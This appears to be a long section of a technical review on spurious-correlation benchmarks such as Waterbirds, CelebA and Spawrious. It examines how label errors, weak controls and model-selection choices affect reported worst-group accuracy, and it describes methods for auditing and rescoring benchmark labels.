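| Chosen neurons off | 78.9 | 80.6 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| Random autoencoder features off | 77.8 | 78.9 | 22.4 | 22.6 |

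The strict gains amount to very few images. On Waterbirds, the gain of 2.2 points is 14 of the 642 images in the group. The CelebA group scores move in steps of 1/180, so the strict gain is 6 images and the relaxed gain is 16. The overall CelebA scores move in steps of 1/720, which suggests that the test used 180 images from each of the four groups instead of the full test set.

Label errors could matter at this scale. The task is to recognise gender, so a blond woman recorded as a man has the wrong class label. At the 4.2% error rate that Wu and colleagues estimated for images recorded as male, about 8 of the 180 "blond men" would be women, and the true number could be higher. An edit that made CLIP classify some of these women as men would raise its measured accuracy. The relaxed gain of 91 images on Waterbirds is too large for label errors alone to explain, since only about 45 images in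 that group have the wrong species label.

The headline figures in the main results table also come from the autoencoder that scored best on the test set at each layer. This choice made little difference on CelebA, where all five autoencoders at layer 7 gained 5 or 6 images under the strict condition. On Waterbirds the result depends on the choice, because the three autoencoders at layer 5 reached 36.6%, 25.6% and 22.4% under the relaxed condition.

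The appendix also reveals a mistake in the main table. For layer 2 on Waterbirds, the table pairs an overall accuracy of 71.95% with a worst-group accuracy of 24.61%, but the two figures come from different autoencoders. The autoencoder with the higher overall accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.65%. The layer 0 row has the same problem.

The random-feature control is weak. Some of these autoencoders use only 64 of their 49,152 features at a time, so a random feature is almost always inactive already, and switching it off changes nothing. In most of the control results, both accuracies match the unedited model's to the last digit. A stronger control would switch off features that are just as active on the test images but unrelated to hair or scenery.

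### Amplifying the bird helps more than removing the background

A newer method locates heads automatically and then both removes and adds information. Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, call it Locate-Then-Correct. It has four steps:

1. Take images from the minority groups and find which heads push CLIP towards or away from the correct class.
2. Compare the images that CLIP gets wrong with those it gets right. Heads that matter more in the wrong answers count as spurious, and heads that matter more in the right answers count as class heads.
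3. Set the spurious heads to their mean.
4. Ask GPT-4o for visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds, turn these into directions in CLIP's vector space, and amplify the class heads' output along them.

The paper used the original Waterbirds, and its test set has matching counts: 5,794 images, 2,897 of them in the minority groups. The paper lists 4,795 validation images, 240 of them in the minority groups, but those are the counts for the training set, so the method apparently used training labels to locate its heads. By the earlier estimate of species errors, only about 4 of those 240 images are mislabelled, too few to affect the choice of heads much.

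The ablation results separate the two changes:

| Worst-group accuracy | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No edit | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
| Spurious heads set to mean | 62.5 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Class heads amplified | 67.3 | 72.9 | 69.7 |
| Both | 73.3 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| Both, on random heads | 36.9 | 15.2 | 43.1 |

Amplification alone does better than removal alone in every model, and on ViT-L it accounts for almost all of the gain. So a higher score after this kind of edit is weak evidence that the model has lost its information about the background. The result also depends on what GPT-4o writes. Over three sets of visual differences, worst-group accuracy for ViT-H averaged 66.7% with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. The paper gives "water background" and "land background" as an example pair of differences, although amplifying that pair would presumably strengthen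 the spurious cue.

Random heads do much worse than no edit on Waterbirds, so finding the right heads clearly matters there. The same control gives a different result on GenderBias-VL, a set of generated pictures of people at work. Yeo and colleagues measured the gap in accuracy between male and female workers in the ten most affected occupations. For ViT-H, setting the spurious heads to their mean reduced this gap from 67.7 to 59.5 points. Editing random heads in both ways reduced it to 33.4, not far from the full method's 27.4. The random edits may have reduced the gap by making both accuracies worse.

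The gains nearly disappeared on ordinary photographs. On the uncommon-background half of CounterAnimal, Locate-Then-Correct raised accuracy by 0.4, 0.2 and 1.1 points in the three models, while switching off the location heads chosen by the 2023 method lowered it by 2.2, 3.6 and 1.3 points. CounterAnimal is harder because the model must choose among 1,000 classes. Even so, a gain of 20 or 30 points on birds pasted onto backgrounds poorly predicts the benefit on real scenes.

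Yeo and colleagues also reran the 2023 method on the original Waterbirds. With ViT-L it scored 61.8%, compared with 72.9% in the original paper. The dataset and OpenCLIP model size were the same in both papers, so differences in set-up alone can change an edited model's score by 11 points.

### Erasing a direction from text models

Editing can reduce accuracy much more in text models. Ravuru and Srivastava tested which surface patterns a classifier relied on, then used LEACE to erase them. BERT's accuracy fell by about 15 points on MultiNLI and from 80.1% to 62.6% on SNLI, a similar dataset. RoBERTa lost only 2 points on SNLI.

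Several of the erased patterns measure word overlap between the two sentences, which can mislead a model but is also real evidence, since a sentence that follows from another often repeats its words. RoBERTa relied on six of the patterns and BERT on nine, which may partly explain why erasure hurt BERT more. Erasing the same number of random directions would help show how much of the damage came from losing these particular patterns. MultiNLI's own worst-group score couldn't resolve the question, because its negation groups overlap with the patterns LEACE removed.

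On CivilComments, LEACE raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 65.4% for BERT and from 55.7% to 64.6% for RoBERTa, while DFR reached about 72% for both. One of the erased patterns was insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are valid evidence of toxicity. Both experiments used the standard labels, so they don't show how LEACE would perform on cleaned text.

Bias in Bios, a common test of methods that erase gender from representations, also has a leaked cue. De-Arteaga and colleagues built it in 2019 from nearly 400,000 online biographies, and the task is to predict each person's occupation. The gender labels come from the pronouns in the text, so the pronouns reveal gender completely, and first names usually do too.

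A direction fitted to these biographies may mostly capture "he" and "she". Erasing it could make gender look unpredictable while the classifier still has weaker clues, such as a women's college or a mention of a husband. If an edit changes only one summary vector in a middle layer, later layers can also recover the pronouns from the activations of the other words. De-Arteaga and colleagues also tested classifiers on biographies without names and pronouns. An auditor could fit LEACE on the full text and then check whether a nonlinear classifier still recovers gender from that stripped version.

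### A shift towards one class can look like robustness

CLIP's answers also depend on the wording of the class descriptions, and a new wording can make one class more likely on every image. In the 2023 results, unedited ViT-H was right on 69.8% of waterbirds on water, 37.2% of waterbirds on land, 71.0% of landbirds on water and 96.4% of landbirds on land. If a new prompt made "waterbird" answers 15 points more common in all four groups, these accuracies would become 84.8%, 52.2%, 56.0% and 81.4%. Worst-group accuracy would rise by 15 points, more than twice the gain from switching off the location heads, but the background gap would stay at 29.0 points.

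A difference in prompts may explain why Yeo and colleagues report 50.3% for unedited ViT-H, 13 points above the figure from Gandelsman and colleagues. Yeo and colleagues used "A photo of a" followed by the class name, and Gandelsman and colleagues may have used a different prompt. Neither paper tests whether the prompt explains the difference.

Wrong labels increase the measured gain from such a shift. In this example, the new prompt would gain about 7 images, or 1 point, from landbirds mislabelled as "waterbirds on land". An edit that favours "landbird" would lose credit for correct answers.

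A simple control is to add a constant to the unedited model's "waterbird" score, choosing the constant on the validation set, and compare the result with the edited model's. If the edited model still does better and the background gap has fallen, a class shift can't fully explain the gain.

Testing whether an edit's gain survives cleaning should also take less work than testing a debiasing method's gain, which requires all four combinations of original or corrected training and test labels. When researchers choose the heads without any Waterbirds labels, as in the 2023 experiment, there are no training labels to vary, so they only have to score the saved answers of the edited and unedited models against both the original and the corrected test labels.

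## With correct labels, would these benchmarks rank methods reliably?

Correct labels alone would probably not make the rankings reliable. The benchmarks pose different problems, and a method's rank also depends on the data it receives and how researchers tune it. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared worst-group accuracies published by Yang and colleagues. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, a dataset of common objects, plants and animals in settings such as grass, rock or water.

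Across all the methods, scores on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated, and even scores on Waterbirds and CelebA had only a mild positive correlation. The standard deviation of the methods' scores was 5.8 points on NICO++ and 6.2 on Waterbirds, so neither benchmark was too easy or too hard to separate them.

Chance may explain part of the disagreement. The three NICO++ scores that Bell and colleagues report from their own training runs are 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78%, which equal 15, 16 and 17 out of 45. Scores would move in these steps if the worst group had 15 test images and results were averaged over three runs, or if the group had 45 images. With 15 images, each image accounts for 6.7 points of accuracy, more than the standard deviation between methods. The Waterbirds winner also changed in the new runs, although the dataset and its labels were the same. LISA, which trains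 on blends of two examples, came first with 87.0%.

### Three requirements for a useful benchmark

Bell and colleagues tested 22 methods on eight benchmarks and on two datasets that they built as controls. They argue that a benchmark should meet three requirements:

- *ERM failure*: ordinary training does much worse on some groups than on others. The measure is the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across groups.
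- *Discriminative power*: different methods get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- *Convergent validity*: benchmarks that pose similar problems rank methods similarly.

To test convergent validity, they needed a way to tell how similar two benchmarks are. Their statistic $K$ measures how much the spurious correlation adds to a task's difficulty:

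$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}} \mid X_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}}, M_{RW})}{P(Y_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}} \mid X_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}}, M_{ERM})}$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are the inputs and recorded labels of the worst test group. $M_{ERM}$ is a model from ordinary training. $M_{RW}$ is the same model trained with each example weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group, so a waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. $K$ is positive if reweighting makes the recorded labels in the worst group more probable. A value near zero means reweighting hardly helps, so the cue is probably not the main difficulty.

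For Waterbirds, $K$ is 1.32. If this is an average per image, as the size of the published values suggests, reweighting multiplies the probability of the recorded label by about $e^{1.32} \approx 3.7$. For CelebA, where $K$ is 2.39, the factor is about 11.

A simpler measure would be how often the cue and the label occur together, but that ignores whether a model can use the cue. A model that takes only greyscale images can't use a link between colour and label, however strong it is. Bell and colleagues altered Waterbirds to check that $K$ responds to such differences. $K$ rose when they strengthened the correlation or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds.

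However, randomly flipping background labels also made $K$ less able to detect the correlation. The group sizes may explain this. If 5% of the background labels in the training set were wrong, the group labeled as waterbirds on land would contain about 53 waterbirds on water and 53 that were actually on land. Half of that group's extra weight would then go to images that support the cue. A benchmark with many attribute errors could therefore have a low $K$ even though models rely heavily on its cue.

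### Which benchmarks pass

Bell and colleagues correlated each benchmark's scores across methods with those of every other benchmark, then plotted the correlations against the difference in $K$. Agreement should fall as the difference grows. The last column below shows how steeply it falls, so a higher number is better. The two controls are Citybirds, which puts the Waterbirds birds on urban and rural backgrounds, and Animals vs. Plants, which uses the continent as a cue that models can hardly detect.

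| Benchmark | $K$ | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
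| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG, whose nine broad ImageNet classes tend to appear against certain backgrounds, meets none of the requirements. MultiNLI meets the first two but fails convergent validity. NICO++ has a $K$ of −0.47, far from the 1.32 of Waterbirds, so Bell and colleagues would expect the two datasets to rank methods differently. DFR's opposite ranks on them therefore don't prove that either dataset is faulty.

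Some of these verdicts are weaker than they look. The version of ImageNetBG in this test has no background labels, so the analysis could only compare classes. The result shows that this version can't measure reliance on backgrounds, but models may still rely on them. The MultiNLI verdict is weak because Bell and colleagues note that $K$ values from image and text models aren't comparable, yet all the benchmarks they compared MultiNLI with, except CivilComments, contain images.

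Convergent validity also can't detect a fault that two benchmarks share. Bell and colleagues made Citybirds with the Waterbirds script and changed only the choice of backgrounds, so Citybirds probably has the same species errors. A method that learns these errors would score higher on both datasets, and the benchmarks would agree partly because of them.

Bell and colleagues suggest choosing a method for a new dataset by computing its $K$, finding the benchmark with the closest value, and using the method that won there. In their test, this choice was the best or tied for best on five of eight datasets. But averaged over all eight, it beat GroupDRO, the method with the best average over all benchmarks, by only about 0.3 points. ReSample, which draws equally from each group and had the best average over valid benchmarks only, beat GroupDRO by about 0.8. On MetaShift, which shows cats and dogs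 indoors and outdoors, the closest-benchmark rule did 7.7 points worse than ReSample. Computing $K$ also requires group labels, and someone who has those can compare the methods directly on their own data.

### Last-layer retraining works mainly by balancing groups

Methods can also perform differently because they use different data. LaBonte and colleagues had reported that retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy even when the retraining data were as unbalanced as the original training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*.

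They initially hypothesised that during ordinary training, the network's features for each class collapse towards the class average, which the majority groups dominate. New examples wouldn't have collapsed features, so a last layer fitted to them might treat the groups more fairly. But the features hadn't collapsed after the usual number of training steps, or even after three times as many.

Hill and colleagues then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately in the original training data and the retraining data, while keeping the amount of data constant. To make the comparison fair, they also trained ERM on the retraining data. Retraining gave a significant gain only when its data had a better group balance than the original training data. When they kept each dataset's normal proportions and didn't balance the classes, retraining gave no clear gain on any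 of the four standard datasets.

Better balance also explains several earlier successes. On Waterbirds, LaBonte and colleagues had retrained on part of the balanced validation set. On CelebA and CivilComments, their method of balancing classes had weakened the ERM model, which left more room for improvement. AFR, the method of Qiu and colleagues, balances the groups indirectly by giving each retraining example a weight

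$$\omega_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the ERM model gives to the recorded label, $\beta_{y_i}$ is larger for rarer classes, and $\gamma$ is a setting. With $\gamma = 4$, an image whose label gets a probability of 10% counts about 35 times as much as one at 99%. Minority images tend to get low probabilities, so they gain weight without any group labels. Mislabelled images gain weight too, which fits AFR's steep decline under label noise.

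The explanation fits some datasets better than others. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, so equal groups aren't always best. Hill and colleagues also used the uncorrected Waterbirds labels, but those errors can't explain the similar results on CelebA and CivilComments.

On Waterbirds, GroupDRO trains on 56 images of waterbirds on land. DFR trains its network on the same 56 images, then trains its last layer on another 133 from the validation set. These extra images may explain DFR's 1.5-point lead over GroupDRO in the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues. To compare the methods themselves, researchers would have to give both the same images for training and for choosing settings.

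### Choosing settings without group labels can erase the gain

Liu and colleagues justified JTT's use of a small group-labelled validation set by the cost of labelling a whole training set. Someone who doesn't know which cue is spurious can't label even the small set. Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, measured how much worst-group accuracy is lost in that case. Their *price of unawareness* is

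$$\text{PoU} = \frac{\text{best worst-group test accuracy of any setting tried}}{\text{worst-group test accuracy of the setting with the best average validation accuracy}}$$

A price of 1 means that group labels wouldn't have led to a better choice. The table shows the Waterbirds results for ResNet-18, a smaller network than the usual ResNet-50. The best score, in the last column, is approximately the product of the first two columns.

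| Method | Worst-group accuracy, chosen by average accuracy | Price | Best setting tried |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 44.9 | 1.03 | 46 |
| JTT | 44.5 | 1.36 | 60 |
| Learning from Failure | 51.1 | 1.32 | 68 |
| MaskTune | 35.7 | 1.53 | 54 |

With its best settings, JTT could have beaten ERM by about 14 points, but choosing settings by average accuracy removed that lead. The same selection rule took MaskTune from about 8 points ahead of ERM to 9 behind. These drops somewhat overstate the value of group labels, because the best settings were found on the test set, and choosing with real validation labels would sometimes lead to different ones.

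Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give two reasons why average accuracy is misleading. The validation set normally has the same spurious correlation as the training set, so a model that uses the spurious cue scores well on both. A model may also get worse on majority images for a while as it stops relying on the cue. Average accuracy then drops, and a rule that stops training at the highest average keeps the earlier, more biased model.

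Results for MaskTune on CelebA show how uncertain these comparisons are. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports that many methods that infer groups fall below ERM when researchers choose models by average accuracy, and names MaskTune as the notable exception. Its baseline scores, however, come from the MaskTune paper, which reports 78.0% for MaskTune. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reran the method with a smaller network and 15% of the training images, they got 37.0%, barely above ERM's 34.8%.

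Researchers may be able to choose models without recorded groups. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) proposes using a trained model's behaviour to split the validation set into parts with different mixes of groups, then choosing the model with the highest accuracy on the part where it performs worst. In the datasets with spurious correlations, the inferred parts differed in group composition by 28.7% on average. Such a split could also group mislabelled examples together, as JTT's error set does.

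### Two validation images per minority group

Correct group labels help little if the validation set has almost no minority examples. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five correction methods on five image datasets and deliberately kept the data scarce. For four of the datasets, they used 800 training images and 200 validation images, with only 8 training images and 2 validation images in each minority group.

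A model's accuracy on a minority group of two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Delzer and Bender chose settings by the average of the four group accuracies, so one more correct answer in such a group raised the score by 12.5 points. In a majority group of 98 images, one more correct answer raised it by only 0.26 points.

Suppose the validation set has two minority images, and 20 settings all produce models that classify half of minority images correctly. Each model has a 25% chance of getting both images right, so about five of the 20 would look perfect. A model with 80% accuracy would get both right only 64% of the time. Picking the highest score is then close to picking at random from the models that got both right by luck. Real models tend to fail on the same images, so these figures are only a guide.

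Delzer and Bender saw this problem with P-ClArC, which removes the cue's direction from the activations of one layer. In a version of the CelebA hair-colour task, editing layer 1 gave the highest validation accuracy, but editing layer 6 gave the highest test accuracy. On simple artificial pictures of squares, both accuracies peaked at layer 1. Two examples may be enough when the images in a group differ very little.

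Wrong group labels can make the choice of settings arbitrary even with more data. The fifth dataset, photographs of ovarian follicles, had about 150 validation images. Delzer and Bender replaced its recorded groups with groups inferred from the model's heat maps. With the inferred groups, validation accuracy had no meaningful relationship with test accuracy among the 20 settings of another method, RR-ClArC, that scored best on validation.

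The study's ranking also reflects differences in the data and help each method received. CFKD, which generates altered images and has a "teacher" label them, got the best average group accuracy in six of nine experiments. Its teacher was a model trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, and no other method had this help. DFR was at a disadvantage because it reused 32 training images, most of which the network already classified perfectly. It raised average group accuracy by only 0.4 points on one version of the hair-colour task, but by 10.2 points on the follicle photographs, where it had 372 images.

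### UrbanCars and Spawrious

Newer datasets fix some of these design problems. The task in UrbanCars, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, is to tell urban cars from country cars. The dataset has two spurious cues, the background and an object near the car. Each cue matches the label in 95% of the training images, independently of the other, so both are misleading in only 0.25% of them. Because both cues are recorded, researchers can see whether a method reduces reliance on one but increases reliance on the other, which the four groups of Waterbirds can't show. UrbanCars still consists of cut-out objects pasted onto scenes, so it may have the same leaked cues as Waterbirds.

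Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, generated whole images instead, showing four breeds of dog against six kinds of background. They wanted a harder test than Waterbirds, with more than two classes and no difference in class size that simple balancing could exploit. The dataset has two types of task:

- In the one-to-one task, each breed has its own usual background, which appears in 97% of its images in one training set and 87% in another. In the test set, each breed appears only on a background that went with a different breed.
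- In the many-to-many task, two breeds share two backgrounds and the other two breeds share another two. The pairs of breeds swap backgrounds in the test set.

Every test image breaks the training correlation, so the score doesn't depend on a tiny minority group. Each combination of breed and background has 3,168 images. If the one-to-one test uses all the images for its four combinations, the standard error of a 70% score is about 0.4 percentage points.

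Methods rank differently on Spawrious than on Waterbirds. With ResNet-18, GroupDRO averaged 63.5% over the six versions of the Spawrious task, almost the same as ERM's 63.1%. The best method, MMD-AAE, which makes features from the different training sets more alike, averaged 71.9%. But Lynch and colleagues used the GroupDRO code from DomainBed, a collection of methods for data from several sources. That code normally treats each training set as a group, rather than each combination of class and background. The GroupDRO results on the two benchmarks may therefore come from different versions of the method.

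Generated images also bring new faults. The image generator, Stable Diffusion v1.4, sometimes left out the dog specified in the prompt. Lynch and colleagues ran a captioning program on every image and kept those whose captions contained important keywords, such as "dog". That keyword doesn't confirm the breed, so an image generated from a Labrador prompt could show another kind of dog and still pass the filter with the wrong label. The captioning program may also miss dogs more often against some backgrounds, which would remove difficult images unevenly across backgrounds.

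The generator may also change the dog along with the background. It was trained on real photographs, in which dogs in snow may have thicker coats or different poses than dogs on a beach. A classifier could then fail on a new background partly because the dog looks different, and the benchmark would count that failure as reliance on the background.

Lynch and colleagues set the easy, medium and hard levels by how well an ERM classifier did on different combinations of breed and background. Because they selected combinations rather than individual images the classifier got wrong, their method is less likely to collect wrong labels than the screening used for ImageNet-Hard. Still, if the generator often draws corgis badly in the jungle, ERM will do badly on that combination, and a level may count as "hard" partly because its images are faulty.

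## How does one audit a benchmark for wrong labels and leaked cues?

To check the labels, an auditor writes a labelling rule, samples images from each group, has two people relabel them blind, settles their disagreements, estimates the error rate in each group, and then rescores the models. Programs can speed up the search for wrong labels, but people still have to check the flagged labels. Leaked cues need separate tests, because a model can exploit them even if every label is right.

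### Write the rule before looking at scores

Auditors who use different rules can get very different error rates for the same benchmark. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) cites two audits of the development set of BIRD, a benchmark on which models turn questions into database queries. One audit found errors in 6.9% of the examples it sampled, and the other found errors in 50.1% of the set. *SALUS* attributes the difference to the audits' different methods and definitions of an error.

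Auditors first have to choose whose definition of each label to use. To check whether published scores are sound, they should use the dataset creators' definition, even if they dislike it. Under that definition, a kingfisher in Waterbirds is a landbird. CelebA's creators published no labeling instructions, so auditors have to write their own rule for dark blond hair, dyed hair and blond highlights. The rule also needs a "can't tell" answer for bald heads and hats. Auditors can test a draft on validation images, but they should settle on the final version before they see how it changes any model's score.

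### How many labels to check

If a random sample of $n$ labels contains no errors, the highest error rate $e$ still compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-e)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \quad e \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Finding no errors in 150 checked labels bounds a group's error rate at about 2%, and halving that bound takes twice as many labels. Measuring an error rate takes more labels than showing that it is low. If about 5% of a group's labels are wrong, estimating that rate to within 2 percentage points takes about 460 labels.

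Auditors should check all 180 images of blond men in CelebA's test set, because rescoring requires the correct label for every image and each one accounts for 0.56 percentage points of the group's accuracy. If a random sample of 150 had no wrong labels, auditors could be 95% confident that at most one of the other 30 was wrong, but the sample will probably have some. At ten seconds an image, two people could each label the whole group in half an hour.

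A bound of 2% is less reassuring for a large group. If a check of 150 of the 7,535 men labeled non-blond found no errors, the group could still contain about 150 blond men, nearly as many as the benchmark labels as blond. Ruling out more than 18, a tenth of the number labeled blond, would take an error-free sample of about 1,250. A program that finds likely label errors saves the most work in large groups like this one.

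Random sampling also wastes effort when errors share a cause. About 7% of the "waterbirds on land" in Waterbirds are probably towhees, meadowlarks and pewees, which are landbirds, so a random sample of 150 of these images would contain about ten of them. An auditor who read the list of 200 species next to their classes would find all three mislabeled species in a few minutes.

### Relabel blind, and test the annotators

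Annotators should not see the recorded label or any model's prediction, since either could sway them in a borderline case. Auditors should also mix the groups, because an annotator who receives 180 photographs of men in one batch, nearly all of them blond, will soon guess how the rest are labeled.

Guo added two useful checks to the audit of ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Hard. The annotator's 450 items included 20 repeats, each shown at least 50 items after its first appearance, and 30 images whose labels two earlier relabellings had agreed were correct or agreed were wrong. The annotator reached a decision both times on 12 of the repeats and gave the same answer each time. On the 30 images, they never called a correct label wrong, but they accepted 4 of the 14 wrong labels they decided on.

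Auditors can use such controls to correct an estimate. Let $p_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of labels that the annotator calls wrong, $f_w$ the share of correct labels they call wrong, and $f_c$ the share of wrong labels they accept. The corrected error rate is

$$p = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - f_w}{1 - f_w - f_c}$$

For the ImageNet-Hard images that don't come from ImageNet, this correction raises the error rate from 41% to 57%. However, 4 misses out of 14 are compatible with a true miss rate from about 12% to 55%, so the corrected figure could lie between 40% and 90%. An audit that relies on this correction needs far more than 14 wrong labels among its controls.

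A second annotator catches some of the wrong labels that the first one misses. If each annotator missed 29% of wrong labels independently, both would miss only 8%. In practice they will tend to overlook the same difficult cases, so the gain is smaller.

### Settle disagreements and rescore

Wu and colleagues found that two annotators often disagree about whether hair is blond. A third annotator can break the tie, but the shade is still borderline. It's safer to keep the disputed images in a separate category and score the models with and without them.

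In the ImageNet audit by Northcutt and colleagues, a label counted as wrong if fewer than three of five workers supported it. Of the 2,916 labels that failed this test, only 1,428 had a replacement that most workers agreed on. Most workers saw both the recorded class and the suggested one in 597 images, and neither in 293. The remaining 598 images had no majority answer.

Experts who revise a dataset can miss errors. Zhou and colleagues judged 68 of 200 random BIRD queries to be wrong. Meanwhile, the BIRD team had doctoral students and engineers review the dataset, but 47 of the 68 queries were unchanged in the version it released. Checking a fresh random sample after cleaning would give an estimate of how many errors remain.

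Correcting a class label moves the image to a different group, so auditors have to recompute the groups before they rescore. A dark-haired man mislabeled as blond moves from the group of 180 to one of about 7,500, where he has almost no effect. A blond man found among the non-blond men joins the small group and can noticeably change the worst-group score. If auditors checked only a sample of a group, they can't rescore it directly, but they can put the estimated share of wrong labels into the contamination formula and report a range.

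Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits*, recommend a more cautious approach to test data, in which a person confirms each problem and nobody changes the labels, because examining a test set can bias the scores. That caution makes sense when the people cleaning the data also have a method to promote. Bias is much less likely when annotators work blind through a whole group, and leaving the labels uncorrected would keep any blond men recorded as non-blond out of the blond male group.

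### Programs that find suspects

Confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues used, looks for labels that a model finds unlikely:

1. Train the model on part of the data and predict the rest, rotating the parts so that no prediction comes from a model that saw that example's label.
2. For each class, compute the average probability that the model gives to that class on the examples recorded as belonging to it.
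3. Count an example as probably belonging to another class if its probability for that class exceeds the class's average. These counts give an estimate of how many labels are wrong.
4. Rank all examples by the probability of the recorded class minus that of the likeliest other class, and send the estimated number of worst cases to human reviewers.

The share of flagged labels that workers confirmed as wrong ranged from 15% for handwritten digits to 90% for sound recordings. Some false alarms were correctly labeled images of an object from an unusual view, such as a plane seen from inside its cockpit.

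Methods based on *training dynamics* track how a model learns each example. One of them, area under the margin, measures the gap between the score of the recorded label and the highest score among the other classes throughout training. A correct label usually gets the highest score early on, while a wrong one scores below another class until the model memorises it.

Both approaches can mistake a minority group for a set of errors, because correctly labelled minority examples can also be hard to learn. A waterbird on land, for example, has a background typical of the other label. Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, tested several noise-removal methods, including area under the margin, on data with a spurious correlation and about 5,000 wrong labels. Almost all the methods removed nearly every wrong label but threw out correctly labelled minority examples too.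 Giving the minority examples 50 times the weight in training largely prevented this.

Stromberg and colleagues explain that methods for finding minority examples can make the reverse mistake. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) proposes another way to find minority images from a training signal. On Waterbirds, the method flagged 70.4% of them, about ten times the rate for majority images. An auditor who treated the flagged images as suspected label errors and deleted them would remove most of the minority images, which the benchmark depends on. It's therefore better to rank suspects within each group and use the ranking only to set the order in which people check them.

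### Reading wrong labels from a finished model

Once a model has memorised a wrong label, it predicts that label confidently, so its predictions no longer reveal the error. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, look at its gradients instead. The gradient $g_i(y)$ shows how each parameter would have to change for the model to fit example $i$ better with label $y$. They keep only the relative sizes of these changes:

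$$q_i(y) = \frac{|g_i(y)|}{\|g_i(y)\|_1}$$

Memorising a label shrinks the whole gradient towards zero, but dividing by its total size cancels that effect, and the remaining pattern still depends on what the image shows. Let $\mu_c$ be the average pattern for the examples recorded as class $c$. Let $S_c$ be the cosine similarity between $\mu_c$ and the example's own pattern under label $y$, which is 1 if the two patterns have the same proportions. The method measures how well label $y$ fits the example by

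$$\text{fit}(y) = S_y - \max_{c \neq y} S_c$$

The method then swaps the recorded label for the closest other class, recomputes the pattern, and flags the example if the new label fits better. For instance, the pattern for a cat labelled "dog" doesn't match that of a typical dog or a typical cat, but it matches the typical cat once the label is changed to "cat".

Li and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with labels from careless annotators. About 40% of the labels in its noisiest version are wrong, and the trained model had memorised 99% of those. The method scored a wrong label as more suspicious than a right one 96.5% of the time, compared with 75.7% for a ranking by loss. The table compares the method with confident learning on 11 sets of noisy image labels.

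| | Confident learning | Label swap |
|---|---:|---:|
| Extra models to train | 4 | 0 |
| Time on CIFAR | about 23 minutes | 14 seconds |
| Flagged labels that are wrong | 85% | 94% |
| Number flagged, relative to the true number of errors | 93% | 74% |

The label-swap method mainly finds clear mistakes. On 1,000 species of plants and animals, it found 97% of the labels changed to a random species but only 49% of those changed to a related one. It also works less well on text, where the figure equivalent to the 96.5% above averaged 72.3%.

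The experiments don't include a spurious correlation benchmark, which could be harder still. The average pattern for "landbird" in Waterbirds comes mostly from birds on land, so a correctly labelled waterbird on land might fit it better after the swap and be flagged by mistake. The wrong species labels could instead go undetected, because the model may have learned them as a rule.

### The bias from checking only failures

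Many auditors look only at images that a model gets wrong, because wrong labels are common there. They then miss the wrong labels that the model repeats. In an invented example, 20 of the 180 men recorded as blond have dark hair. Models A and B both classify 144 of the 160 real blond men correctly. Model A has picked up the labellers' habits and calls 15 of the dark-haired men blond, while model B calls none of them blond. The scores then depend on whose failures the auditor checks before removing the wrong labels:

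| Images checked | Wrong labels removed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| none | 0 | 88.3% | 80.0% |
| model A's failures | 5 | 90.9% | 82.3% |
| model B's failures | 20 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| all 180 | 20 | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Checking only model A's failures leaves it 8.6 points ahead of an equally good model. Checking both models' failures removes that gap in this example, but it can't reveal a wrong label that both models predict. Guo's lenient scoring of ImageNet-Hard had the same bias, because its corrections could only raise a model's score.

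### Vision-language models as judges

Vision-language models can review far more images than people can, but their reliability varies with the kind of image. Guo used two, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, as judges and showed them each image with its recorded classes and up to four alternatives that classifiers had suggested. A label counted as wrong only if both judges rejected it. In the table, precision is the share of rejected labels that people also found wrong, and recall is the share of labels people found wrong that the judges rejected.

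| Images | Wrong labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNet, random | 11% | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| ImageNet, screened for model failures | 50% | 0.86 | 0.68 |
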